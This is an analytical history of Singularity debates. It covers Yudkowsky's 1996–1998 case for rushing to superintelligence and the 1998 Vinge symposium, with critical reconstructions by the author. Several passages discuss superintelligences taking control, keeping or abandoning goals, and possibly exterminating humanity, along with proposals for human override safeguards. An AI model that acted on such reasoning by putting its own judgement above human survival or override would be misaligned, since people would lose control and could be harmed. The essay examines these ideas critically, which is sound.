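The clearest sign in his favour is that machines now do part of the work of improving machines. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The company's stated aim is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well inside Vinge's window. The increase also fits his expectation that automation would move into higher levels of work, although the share of tasks completed does not measure how many jobs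 are automated or how many people are unemployed.

In 1993 Vinge expected minds above the human level to come first and then speed up research, but the speeding-up has begun with systems that still fail at many things a competent person can do. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models. It is hard to find a single "smarter than human" threshold in results like these. By Vinge's own 2007 definition, which requires creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, the Singularity has not come. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would be much the easier route, but the tasks in OpenAI's count are those that the agents finished alone.

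The approach to the Singularity has also felt less strange than Vinge expected. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes how odd it seemed that daily life continued after computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Vinge probably would not have counted that as the Singularity. Soon after his last novel came out, he told a Gizmodo reporter that it would be "very obvious" (*Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*). The period he forecast for it runs to the end of 2030.

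## Yudkowsky's argument that the Singularity is the goal to act on, 1996 to 1998

Vinge gave little advice because he thought nobody could see past the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that limit, but between the ages of seventeen and nineteen he argued that people should hurry towards the Singularity because they did not know what was good and a superintelligence could find out.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians' list how he first came across the Singularity. He grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about life extension and other transhumanist projects, and he wanted to walk through his favourite fictional worlds as an upload and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and, on page 47, read the sentence about a singularity where extrapolation breaks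 down. He thought "Yes, he's right", and then "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

### "Staring into the Singularity"

A few months later he put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on his website. In his announcement of 18 November (Yudkowsky 1996, in *Sites*), he wrote that it was meant to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. The essay also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", to serve until somebody found the real one: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" *Transhuman Page*, a transhumanist directory of links, lists the essay as dramatic and original.

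The essay opens with the speculation about ever shorter doubling times that Yudkowsky later called half-serious. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes it from the version then online. Yudkowsky starts from the familiar claim that computing speed doubles every two years. He changes this to every two years of work, then to every two subjective years of work. He imagines artificial researchers running on the computers they are improving, so once their speed has doubled, they do two years of thinking in one calendar year. After machines reach human equivalence, each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before.

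The four-year limit follows from this halving. The first doubling takes two years, and each later doubling takes half of the time remaining. After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, which is always less than four. After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about a day and a half remains before the limit. If t is the time in years since human equivalence, the speed at each doubling is 4/(4 − t) times the original, which is the same kind of curve that von Foerster fitted to population. With a fixed doubling time of two years, the machines would be only four times as fast after four years, when Yudkowsky's series reaches infinite speed.

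The result depends on every part of the work speeding up together. Suppose a tenth of each two-year cycle is factory work and physical experiments that take ten weeks however fast the researchers think. Then no doubling can take less than ten weeks, so speed is finite on every date. Growth would still be extraordinary, with speed eventually doubling about every ten weeks, but it would be exponential. Yudkowsky became more careful about hardware. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he guessed that giving chip engineers much faster computers might cut the doubling time only from eighteen months to seventeen, because computing power was not, as far as he knew, what limited their research. The guess does not refute the essay, since those engineers still think at human speed, but it does suggest that a chip company needs more than computing power to speed up its work.

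Yudkowsky dated the Singularity to 2021 by combining current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power. Like the calculation in the Extropian FAQ, this one considers only hardware and allows no time for developing software. It reminded Papworth of a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators, whose number had grown from 170 to 85,000, would make up a third of humanity by 2019. By the end of 2021, no machine could match people in all areas.

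After giving the date, Yudkowsky added that personally he would "like to do it sooner". The series does not support that preference, because a sum of time intervals has no bearing on whether people should welcome the Singularity.

### As soon as possible, or as likely as possible

Three days after the announcement, a reader named Tim Freeman wrote to Yudkowsky to dispute the interim goal. Yudkowsky forwarded their correspondence to the list as *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996). Freeman agreed that the Singularity was worth reaching but thought people should aim to reach it "with as high a probability as possible". His first priority was for somebody to get there, and his second was to get there himself. He considered the suffering in the meantime small compared with what would be lost if the Singularity never came.

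Freeman was in less of a hurry, partly because he thought nobody knew how to build a stable society of transhumans, or even one stable transhuman. He saw a good chance that the Singularity would not arrive by 2035 and advised people to make sure they could wait, by eating less to slow ageing and, as second best, by signing up for cryonics. But he did not think haste and safety always conflicted. He recalled Drexler's remark that starting work on nanotechnology early, while the supporting technology was primitive, would leave more time between the first public alarm and the consequences.

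Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path to the Singularity was also the one most likely to succeed. He argued that if it did not happen by 2035, it would not happen at all, because people lacked time, not technology. "How long do you think things are going to last?" he asked. He thought the right group of companions could raise enough money to reach it within five years. The last stage, he said, might take fourteen hours after he, or the right "Algernons", walked into a nanotechnology laboratory.

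Yudkowsky called people with artificially enhanced minds "Algernons". On a companion page to the essay he had proposed "Algernon's Law", that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He reasoned that evolution would already have adopted an easy improvement that had no drawbacks, so an enhanced person should expect a drawback somewhere. He nevertheless told Freeman that even an unstable transhuman could probably reach the Singularity in three months, and that those who did not survive would "make the sacrifice".

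His claim about the fastest path is reasonable if disaster is about equally likely every year, because an earlier Singularity leaves fewer years for one to happen. But it also requires that hurrying not make the outcome worse. A project that takes five years may be more likely to produce a superintelligence than one that takes thirty, and also more likely to produce a bad one. Yudkowsky did not weigh these against each other because he did not believe a bad one was possible. "The Powers will be ethical", he wrote, using Vinge's fictional name for superintelligences, and he said he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow. He thought they would take people apart for their atoms, without keeping copies, only if human survival threatened them and human life had no meaning.

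Freeman worried that he would have nothing to contribute if he were revived, though he expected no cruelty from whoever revived him. He saw no important difference between being irrelevant and being dead. Yudkowsky answered that people would be upgraded after they were uploaded, which would take only a tiny fraction of a Power's attention.

### Why the Powers would be ethical

Yudkowsky had told the list that life after the Singularity was incomprehensible, yet he was certain about the morals of those who would live then. In early December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship", a subscriber writing as Twirlip asked how he could be so sure. Twirlip suspected that intelligence might level off at some universal point instead of rising for ever. In a long reply, Yudkowsky conceded that his statements had sounded like faith to anyone who had not seen his reasoning.

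Yudkowsky began with incomprehensibility, defining smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then imagined a "Perceptual Transcend", a change that makes everything a mind could previously invent obvious to it, and everything it could previously comprehend obvious in retrospect. A mind one such step above ours would take in all human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. He thought enough computing power could bring this about by brute force, but he left open whether new kinds of thought would follow and admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds.

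Yudkowsky's argument about ethics began with an example. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and wants to blow their nose to stop an itch. The chain ends with the itch, which evolution made unpleasant. Yudkowsky thought nearly all human goals ended this way, in something that evolution or upbringing had supplied without justification. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself, and compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused beginning of all other causes. He argued that a mind that questioned all its goals would eventually think of looking for such a goal. If it could not find one immediately, it would make finding one its interim goal, as he had done.

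Yudkowsky then wrote that the Power would be ethical depending on whether such a meaning could override its built-in goals. He expected a clever enough mind to regard a goal with no justification as a defect and abandon it. But discovering that a goal has no justification would move only a mind that already wanted its goals to be justified. A chess program whose only goal is to win could discover that winning serves no further goal, and it would still have no reason to stop trying to win.

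Twirlip had also asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer: "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me." In a private letter that Yudkowsky answered on the list, a correspondent questioned the self-justifying goal, arguing that "self-justifying" is an empty phrase because justification is a relation between two different things. Yudkowsky replied that reference is also a relation, yet some sentences refer to themselves. This answers the charge of emptiness, but nobody has produced a self-justifying goal, while self-referring sentences are easy to write. His own example of something self-justifying was the reason anything exists at all, which is also unknown. The correspondent mainly complained that Yudkowsky treated important open questions as closed, and on this point the complaint seems fair.

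In 1996 Yudkowsky took "the Powers will be ethical" to mean that he would survive and become one of them. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he admitted that he had not had the faintest idea what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good could involve "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He thought the fate of human beings depended on whether superintelligences would need the atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and the arguments changed every month. In his September 1998 message, he wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for everyone else, so personal survival could no longer be his reason for pursuing the Singularity.

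### The argument of December 1998

Yudkowsky believed he had found a better reason to make the Singularity his goal. On 2 December, he told the list that his argument had been "merely" rational for quite some time before he reduced it to pure logic (Yudkowsky, 1998). He wanted logic because he distrusted the goals people are born with, which he saw as left over from hunter-gatherer tribes. He wrote that someone who put survival first was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings".

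Alejandro Dubrovsky, another subscriber, asked to see the chain of logic. Yudkowsky (1998) set it out in three compressed steps, which become clearer when spread over five:

1. Start with no goals and no values.
2. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero.
3. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices are equally good, so this case makes no difference to any choice. One can act as if something has value, however unlikely that is.
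4. Nobody knows what has value, but a superintelligence is the best way to find out, and it would pursue whatever it found.
5. Creating a superintelligence therefore has positive value, as a means to a goal that is still unknown.

Yudkowsky said the two claims in the fourth step were very probable statements about the physical world but were too complex to justify in the message. In his plain-language summary, he said he did not see anything for a superintelligence to do except what was right.

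In these steps, Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have real answers, which are the same for every observer and do not depend on anyone's opinion. He expected these answers to be "as strange and alien as quantum physics or general relativity". He also assumed that nobody knew what they were. He called the two assumptions together "Externalism" and said that rational debate about morality required it, although the logic of the steps did not. But the fourth step needs the first assumption. If different minds have different correct values, a superintelligence might discover and pursue its own, which could be of no use to anyone else.

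Nick Bostrom rejected the second assumption and so called the argument unsound. Yudkowsky conceded that he should perhaps have distinguished absolute knowledge from probabilistic knowledge. This concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. Complete ignorance of morality would give a person no reason to oppose a plan that might kill everybody, but someone who is 99% sure that killing everybody would be wrong has good reason to oppose it, even without absolute knowledge.

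### Testing the steps

The first step starts from a blank slate, but it is hard to take without assuming some values. Yudkowsky defended his belief in real moral answers by saying that if there were none, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to act as if there were some. But a mind with no values wants nothing and has no reason to look for the right values. Paul Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, objected that the goal of "pure logic" was as arbitrary as the goals of evolution, since an evolved brain produced both. As both were arbitrary, he chose "life over death". Hughes went too far in treating all logic as a branch of neurology, because an evolved brain can still do sums correctly. But he was right that choosing to follow logic wherever it led was itself a preference.

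The third step is correct as arithmetic, because a possibility that adds the same amount to every option cannot change which option is best. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a later critique of his younger self, Yudkowsky noted that zero is not special here, since a world in which everything had an equal value of 100 would not affect the choice either. The mistake is assuming that nothing matters to anyone in a world without objective value. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled asking himself in 2000 whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. They obviously might, and if their preferences count for anything, the choices in the meaningless world are no longer equal and that world can affect which one is best. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to become inactive once it was certain that all goals were worthless, which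 might leave people unharmed. But this was another guess about minds he considered incomprehensible.

Dubrovsky noticed a gap between the second step and the conclusion. A value other than zero might be negative, so finding the meaning of life could be bad. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could know whether life was good or bad, but thought it "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on the answer. That reply works only if the superintelligence does act on what it finds, so the argument now depends on the fourth step.

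A small formula makes this dependence easier to see. It is a reconstruction, with made-up numbers, and does not come from Yudkowsky's messages. Let p be the chance that anything has objective value. Let q be the chance that, if something does, the superintelligence serves it. V is the gain if it does and L is the loss if it does not, both measured against never creating one. For the sake of argument, the world without objective value counts as zero, as he wished. The expected value of creating a superintelligence is then

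p[qV − (1 − q)L].

With V = L = 1, the results look like this:

| Chance that anything has value (p) | Expected value if q = 0.4 | Expected value if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Changing p changes the size of the numbers but not their sign. Yudkowsky was right that one need not know whether life has meaning, but this does not show that one should build a superintelligence, because the sign depends on whether q is greater than L/(V + L). This threshold is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

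In September 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if "the above probabilities" varied between 0% and 90%. These were the probabilities that life has meaning, that human life has meaning, and that people will be upgraded instead of dying, and q was not among them.

Yudkowsky thought q was high. In *Singularity Analysis*, he gave an 85% chance that there was some level of intelligence above which logical goals were certain to defeat arbitrary ones, at least in machines that humans could design. Even without such a level, he thought logical goals were nearly certain to win. He argued that truths are more stable than lies in a mind that keeps rebuilding itself, and that moral questions are questions of truth. If an arbitrary goal faded even once during the rebuilding, it would never come back. He also noted that unusually intelligent people had often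 replaced the goals evolution gave them with their own.

The argument from stability is the best of these, because a goal could disappear at many points in a long series of redesigns. But the mind doing the redesign has the goal too, and so has a reason to copy it carefully. An engineer with a false belief about a bridge learns of the mistake when the bridge collapses, but an arbitrary goal involves no prediction that could fail. The human examples are also ambiguous, since people who reject one inherited desire often do so to satisfy another, such as curiosity or the wish for approval. Dan Fabulich replied to Yudkowsky that a superintelligent mind might not be able to step outside every system of values and choose the real answer. Bostrom likewise said that a superintelligence might recognise what was good without being moved to pursue it.

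Yudkowsky later explained in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* what had kept him from seeing this. He had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that understands it, and had assumed that whatever could compel every mind was also what people mean by "right". By 2004 he was calling his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) a mistake.

Even a high q would not have made the argument reassuring, because V does not measure what happens to people. If the correct values required human extinction, a superintelligence that carried it out would count as a success. Yudkowsky accepted this, telling Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself but would defer to a superintelligence's judgement even if he knew everyone would die as a result. He added that he would not be disappointed if people could grow slowly into Powers instead.

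### The value of waiting

Yudkowsky's five steps compare creating a superintelligence with never creating one, but leave out the possibility of creating one later, after more preparation. If preparation would raise q from 0.6 to 0.8, but waiting carried a one-in-ten chance of some other disaster as bad as a failed superintelligence, the overall chance of success would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, compared with 60% from going ahead immediately. If the chance of disaster were three in ten, waiting would give only 56%, and going ahead immediately would be better. Again p makes no difference, because it affects both options equally. This is the standard Freeman had proposed in 1996, and whether it favours speed depends on estimates that neither he nor Yudkowsky supplied.

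In December 1998, Bostrom argued for taking as many precautions as time allowed. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that delay could be more or less harmful depending on circumstances, but never beneficial. He suggested replacing "Singularity" with "intelligence enhancement", and asked whether it could ever be better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. The comparison fails if the new intelligence belongs to something else, just as a general benefits from being clever but not from creating a clever enemy.

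Yudkowsky also refused to spend time building kindness towards humans into the machine. He warned that a faulty definition of "human" might condemn people to live forever in boredom and pain, unable to upload themselves or die. He wanted programmers to make the machine seek correct answers rather than a particular set of answers. The danger he described was real, but it is as good a reason to work longer on the definition as to leave it out.

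Yudkowsky did not think longer work would help. He compared the Singularity to a "three-billion-ton truck" heading for humanity, which nobody could stop and which might run people over if they tried to slow it down. He wrote that the forces behind it were far too big for anyone to divert. On that view, people could not raise q and could influence only how soon the Singularity came.

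## The 1998 debate over whether the future beyond the Singularity can be known

In September 1998, about three months before Yudkowsky set out his five steps, the economist Robin Hanson ran a public debate on Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to examine any part of it closely, so he asked people to comment only on Vinge's version.

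Hanson invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, as he told the Extropians' list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998). Thirteen people contributed, including Hanson. Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky took part, as did the science-fiction writers David Brin, Gregory Benford and Damien Broderick. Drexler, Good, Moravec and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to every comment, and a two-week open discussion then began on the Extropians' list on 6 September.

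Vinge remarked that most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, but few of the thirteen commentators pressed that doubt. They most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Three claims and a reason to act

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, distinguished three claims covered by the word "Singularity". "Verticality" is the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast, "Superintelligence" is the claim that somebody will create a mind far beyond ours, and "Unpredictability" is the claim that nobody can know beforehand what comes afterwards. He thought Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and somebody had correctly predicted the result, one could say either that there had been no Singularity or that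 there had been one and Vinge had described it wrongly. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but thought it worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

Bostrom also objected to the substance of Unpredictability, which claims that it is impossible to know anything about the world after the Singularity. This is much stronger than saying that people know little about it now. He argued that anyone who believed the claim could see no point in trying to make the Singularity go well, because nobody could predict the results of any present action.

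Suppose a team has built a machine and can either test it for a year or switch it on today. Testing is worth the year only if it makes a good outcome more likely, and if nobody can know anything about what follows, the team has no reason to think it does. Nobody would have a reason to hurry, delay or try to prevent the Singularity either, if the reason is what the world will be like afterwards. But the team does not need a detailed forecast. Believing that testing raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% might be enough, given how much is at stake. Similarly, parents who teach a child to read cannot foresee the child's adult life, but they have good reason to think reading will help.

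A subscriber, Dan Clemmensen, had run into this problem a year earlier. He wanted people to bring about the Singularity before anyone learned to design "evil goo", a destructive form of nanotechnology, yet he defined the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied on 1 September 1997 that, on this definition, the Singularity would not happen for him if he could predict something meaningful about it, however fast everything changed. He suggested calling the limit on prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the rapid change. He hoped this would make it harder to use the idea as an excuse to close one's mind.

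Clemmensen's plan could be reasonable for someone who was sure that the goo would kill everybody and preferred an unknown future to certain death. But if the goo is only a risk, the plan replaces a danger whose odds people can estimate with one whose odds, by Clemmensen's own definition, they cannot. It also gives no guidance on which kind of Singularity to bring about.

Vinge partly conceded this point. He still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he liked to speculate about them. He wrote that if the transition were slow, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so", which assumes that some speculation can tell people something true.

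### How well a lesser mind can understand a greater one

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish cannot think abstractly. He argued that theories of language and computation sharply distinguish narrow systems from general ones, which can express a wide range of claims, and that people are general systems. Even a very stupid computer program can understand most things if somebody explains them in enough detail. Hanson thought the view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

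Damien Sullivan went further. He thought people were, or could act as, universal computers, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Superhuman minds might be faster and hold bigger ideas, but he expected the difference to be like that between an old PC and a new one, rather than between a computer and a wristwatch. He thought an open-minded person could understand anything they did, "given time and data". But if a machine carries out a plan in a week and a person needs ten thousand years to follow the reasoning, nobody will understand the plan in time to respond, even if it is comprehensible in principle.

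Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, compared people predicting superhuman minds to insects dealing with humans. An insect probably understands nothing, but its instincts amount to a rough working model of the world. Butterflies keep away from large animals, including humans, and fleas and cockroaches live very well alongside us. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything else. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing is predictable, but not a very comforting one. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals doesn't warn it that a farmer is about to spray the field, and the butterfly cannot discover what its model leaves out.

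Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, objected to treating prediction as all or nothing. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain of the result, but people could give Bill Clinton a very high probability of winning. Nielsen also pointed out that physics limits what any mind can do. Even a superintelligence probably cannot send a signal faster than light, because such a signal would allow messages to the past. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore keep learning about the limits of future minds without discovering new physics.

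Nielsen broke Vinge's idea into three hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, machines will take control of every area in which people care about being dominant.
- **Incomprehensibility:** if that happens, nobody can make predictions beyond that point.
- **Defeatism:** new technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict.

He considered the first highly questionable and the other two far too pessimistic. He argued that great intelligence need not come with a wish to rule, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. Superhuman machines might also occupy some niche that people do not use, much as humans and bacteria both flourish. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that the machines might prefer the surface of a neutron star, though second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth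 with humans.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no smarter than a person but draw on an enormous amount of unconscious processing, so that the creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. On 7 September, Hanson told the list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally.

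Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, thought the limit would keep moving because people whose intelligence had been raised could see further ahead. For them, the Singularity would always be in the future. Vinge agreed that "horizon" would be the better word for someone who became more than human. He kept "singularity" partly because he expected a change as great as that from chimpanzee to human, and partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person is there before and after. It would be odd to say that an embryo moved its horizon by growing into a child.

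### Predicting what a superintelligence wants

Whether people would survive depends mostly on what the superintelligences want, rather than on the laws of physics, and Bostrom believed people could predict this too. He argued that people will either create superintelligences or become them, so they can influence what superintelligences value. Superintelligences could then use their advanced technology to make the world fit those values, so he thought the way to predict the future was to find out what the people who build them will value.

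This would not work if very intelligent minds abandoned the values they started with. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to expect them to "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal. Even if humans tended to do this, which he doubted, a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

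He called the resulting picture the "track hypothesis". In this picture, only a fairly small number of values are plausible among the people likely to be influential when the first superintelligence appears. Each would lead the world towards a different end state, and the world would stay on whichever track it entered. A person might know which track the world was on but know little about the destination. For example, someone could know that a superintelligence will fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, but be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that or imagine how it would feel. People could still choose sensibly between tracks without knowing such details.

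Bostrom acknowledged that his forecast depends on the builders making no serious mistake, but he treated mistakes as exceptions. If it is hard to give a machine the values one intends, the builders' values are a poor guide to the outcome, and a park-bench machine could exist even though nobody wanted one. Stable values would then be dangerous, because a mind that never revises its deepest values will never correct an error in them.

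Yudkowsky took the opposite position in his comment. He thought it a "hideously bad idea" to give a machine arbitrary goals, because the symbols in them could change meaning. An instruction to serve humans would be useless if "humans" could come to mean robots. He wanted logic alone to support every goal, so that if the machine's reasoning went wrong, its goals would collapse and it would become inert. He did not show that faulty reasoning would destroy a goal rather than replace it with another.

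The two men returned to the subject in December, when Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a giant truck that nobody could stop or divert. Bostrom (1998) answered that people should latch on to it as early as possible, because doing so would get harder as it sped up, and "try to get into the driver's seat". He wanted to define a moral system that placed great weight on human survival and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to follow it. He proposed safeguards, such as a clause that would let people or their descendants override other rules by democratic decision. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got the values wrong, Bostrom conceded that people might be doomed.

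He also argued that letting people live is a form of insurance. The universe has resources to spare, so letting people live would waste little even if their lives had no moral value, but destroying them would be an immense wrong if their lives had great value. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who said that nobody knew what had value, because someone who does not know has a reason to avoid destroying things that might have it.

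### Destiny, hope and duty

Broderick quoted a scheme by Sandberg that classifies singularities by both their content and the attitude they encourage. In the "Transcension", people become something completely different and unknowable through augmentation or uploading. At the "Inflexion Point", progress passes the steepest part of an S-shaped curve and begins to slow. The "Wall" is the prediction horizon.

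Sandberg called the Transcension "the most dangerous of the three versions, since it is the most overwhelming". He complained that discussions of it end with the statement that nobody can predict anything, just as religious discussions may end with the will of God. He thought this led people to see the Singularity as destiny and feel helpless before it. Bostrom had argued that radical ignorance would leave people with no reason to act, while Sandberg objected that talk of the unknowable also discourages people who do have reasons. Broderick agreed, warning that people who put off thinking about the Singularity because it seems frightening or silly will lose their chance to keep "our hands on the reins".

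Peter McCluskey blamed the word "singularity", which he thought led people with apocalyptic tendencies to turn an S-shaped curve into a vertical step. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion and accepted that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was its implication that something becomes infinite.

Brin placed Vinge in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence, a comparison that scholars of religion later developed. He used the term "techno-transcendentalism" for hopes of rising to a higher state through knowledge and skill, rather than through prayer or discipline as in older versions. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He thought such hopes often came with contempt for existing society.

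Brin nevertheless believed that a singularity was very likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading, so either wisdom would grow quickly or everyone was doomed. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since being terrible doesn't make an outcome less likely, and it is very close to the wishful thinking he had just described. It is a better reason to work for a wiser society. Brin saw three possible futures, which were some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages risky exploration. Vinge replied that the first did not rule out the second, because his version of the Singularity might destroy humanity. He also admitted that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need.

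Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about systems of many interacting agents, was more sceptical about the curves. He thought people always fix on whatever quantity is about to peak, and that they had moved from population to energy use, then to expansion into space, and now to computing power. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. A million times more memory and speed, he thought, might produce only "a lot of very fast insects" unless people also found better ways to design minds.

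Yet Chislenko gave some of the most practical advice in the symposium. He argued that the technologies people were developing would influence the later world, so people had a "historical duty to create tools enabling the future we would like to see". He hoped for a future of many independent minds that cooperate without coercion, with safeguards to keep them in balance, so he recommended work on game and contract theory, secure communication and multi-agent systems. Following this advice requires some confidence that these tools will still have an effect after the transition, but not knowledge of what the later minds will think about.

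### Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Hanson mainly disputed the claim about speed. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard, the engineer does it faster each time, and its intelligence becomes infinite within a finite period. Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings rests on this reasoning. Hanson objected that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the benefit of additional schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores had risen at a steady rate for a century. Computers had made chip engineers much more capable for decades, but chips had kept improving at the same pace because they had become harder to design.

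A small model makes the disagreement precise. It is a reconstruction and does not come from the symposium. Suppose each round of improvement makes the designer 1 + g times faster and makes the next task 1 + h times harder. Each round then takes (1 + h)/(1 + g) times as long as the one before. If the first round takes T years and h is less than g, all the rounds together take

T(1 + g)/(g − h) years.

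If h is at least g, there is no finite total. The results below assume that the first round takes one year and that the designer doubles in speed each time (g = 100%).

| How much harder the next task is (h) | Length of the second round | Length of the fifth round | Time for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 3 weeks | 2 years |
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months | 4 years |
| 90% | 11 months | 10 months | 20 years |
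| 100% | 1 year | 1 year | No end |
| 150% | 15 months | 2 years 5 months | No end |

When h is 100%, the designer's speed grows exponentially, doubling every year. When h is 150%, progress continues but keeps slowing down, and ten doublings take about 33 years instead of ten. Benford, who was also a physicist, had commented that a "simple resistive term", such as friction, can make any singularity non-singular. In this model, that is true only if the resistance is large enough. If tasks get 90% harder each time, the process takes ten times as long but still reaches infinite speed in the model, although physical limits would stop any real machine well before then.

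Neither side could supply the two numbers. Hanson doubted that doubling the number of people in computer research would halve the time between hardware doublings. Yudkowsky replied that his series was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not plausible as a scenario. In his message of 7 September, Hanson had added that progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains got no faster, and that processors had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might have been too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter yet. If he was right, the past century is weak evidence about a period in which machines do most of the thinking.

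The evidence from the past two years bears mainly on g. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed a growing share of their research tasks without help during 2026. But that share does not measure the speed of the whole process. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, the project would be only twice as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Even a speed-up of that size would not show that h is less than g, because it could happen once and then level off. Better evidence would be comparable improvements arriving at shrinking intervals while spending on people and chips stayed about the same.

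### A surge instead of a singularity

More, who wrote the Extropian Principles, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that people would build machines of human ability, but doubted that much better ones would follow quickly, or that the world would change within days or weeks if they did. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not created anything smarter. He also argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and win the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Computers had been common in business for decades before productivity visibly improved.

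Hanson had made a similar argument in economic terms that June in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He explained that production needs many different inputs, so an enormous improvement in one has only a small effect on the total. If generating electricity became almost free, consumers would still pay for transporting it, which was most of the price. To produce very fast growth, a technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment that anyone in the world makes.

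His model shows how demanding this condition is. Let s be the share of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, and i the share of an investment's benefit that goes to the investor. For investors to save the share s, the worst project must have a total annual return of

A = (p − an)/(i − as),

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth and a measures their dislike of risk. Hanson used p = 3%, n = 1.4% and a = 1, and assumed somewhat arbitrarily that i = 50%. He put s at 34% in 1995, which gives a return of 10%. For s to reach 45%, the worst project would have to return 32% a year, and for 49% it would have to return 160%. At that point the economy would grow by 78% a year. By his estimates s had risen from 25% in 1905, or about one percentage point a decade. Another sixteen points at that pace would take 160 years, in line with his forecast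 of very fast growth in roughly a century and a half.

Artificial minds are a strong candidate for the kind of technology Hanson thought unlikely, because almost every kind of production uses skilled work. One bottleneck he cited was the slow training of professionals who understand both computers and the field where they apply them. An organisation that could copy one such professional would not have to train more. Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if "mental capital" can be copied. Other inputs on Hanson's list, such as land, energy and regulatory approval, would still be scarce.

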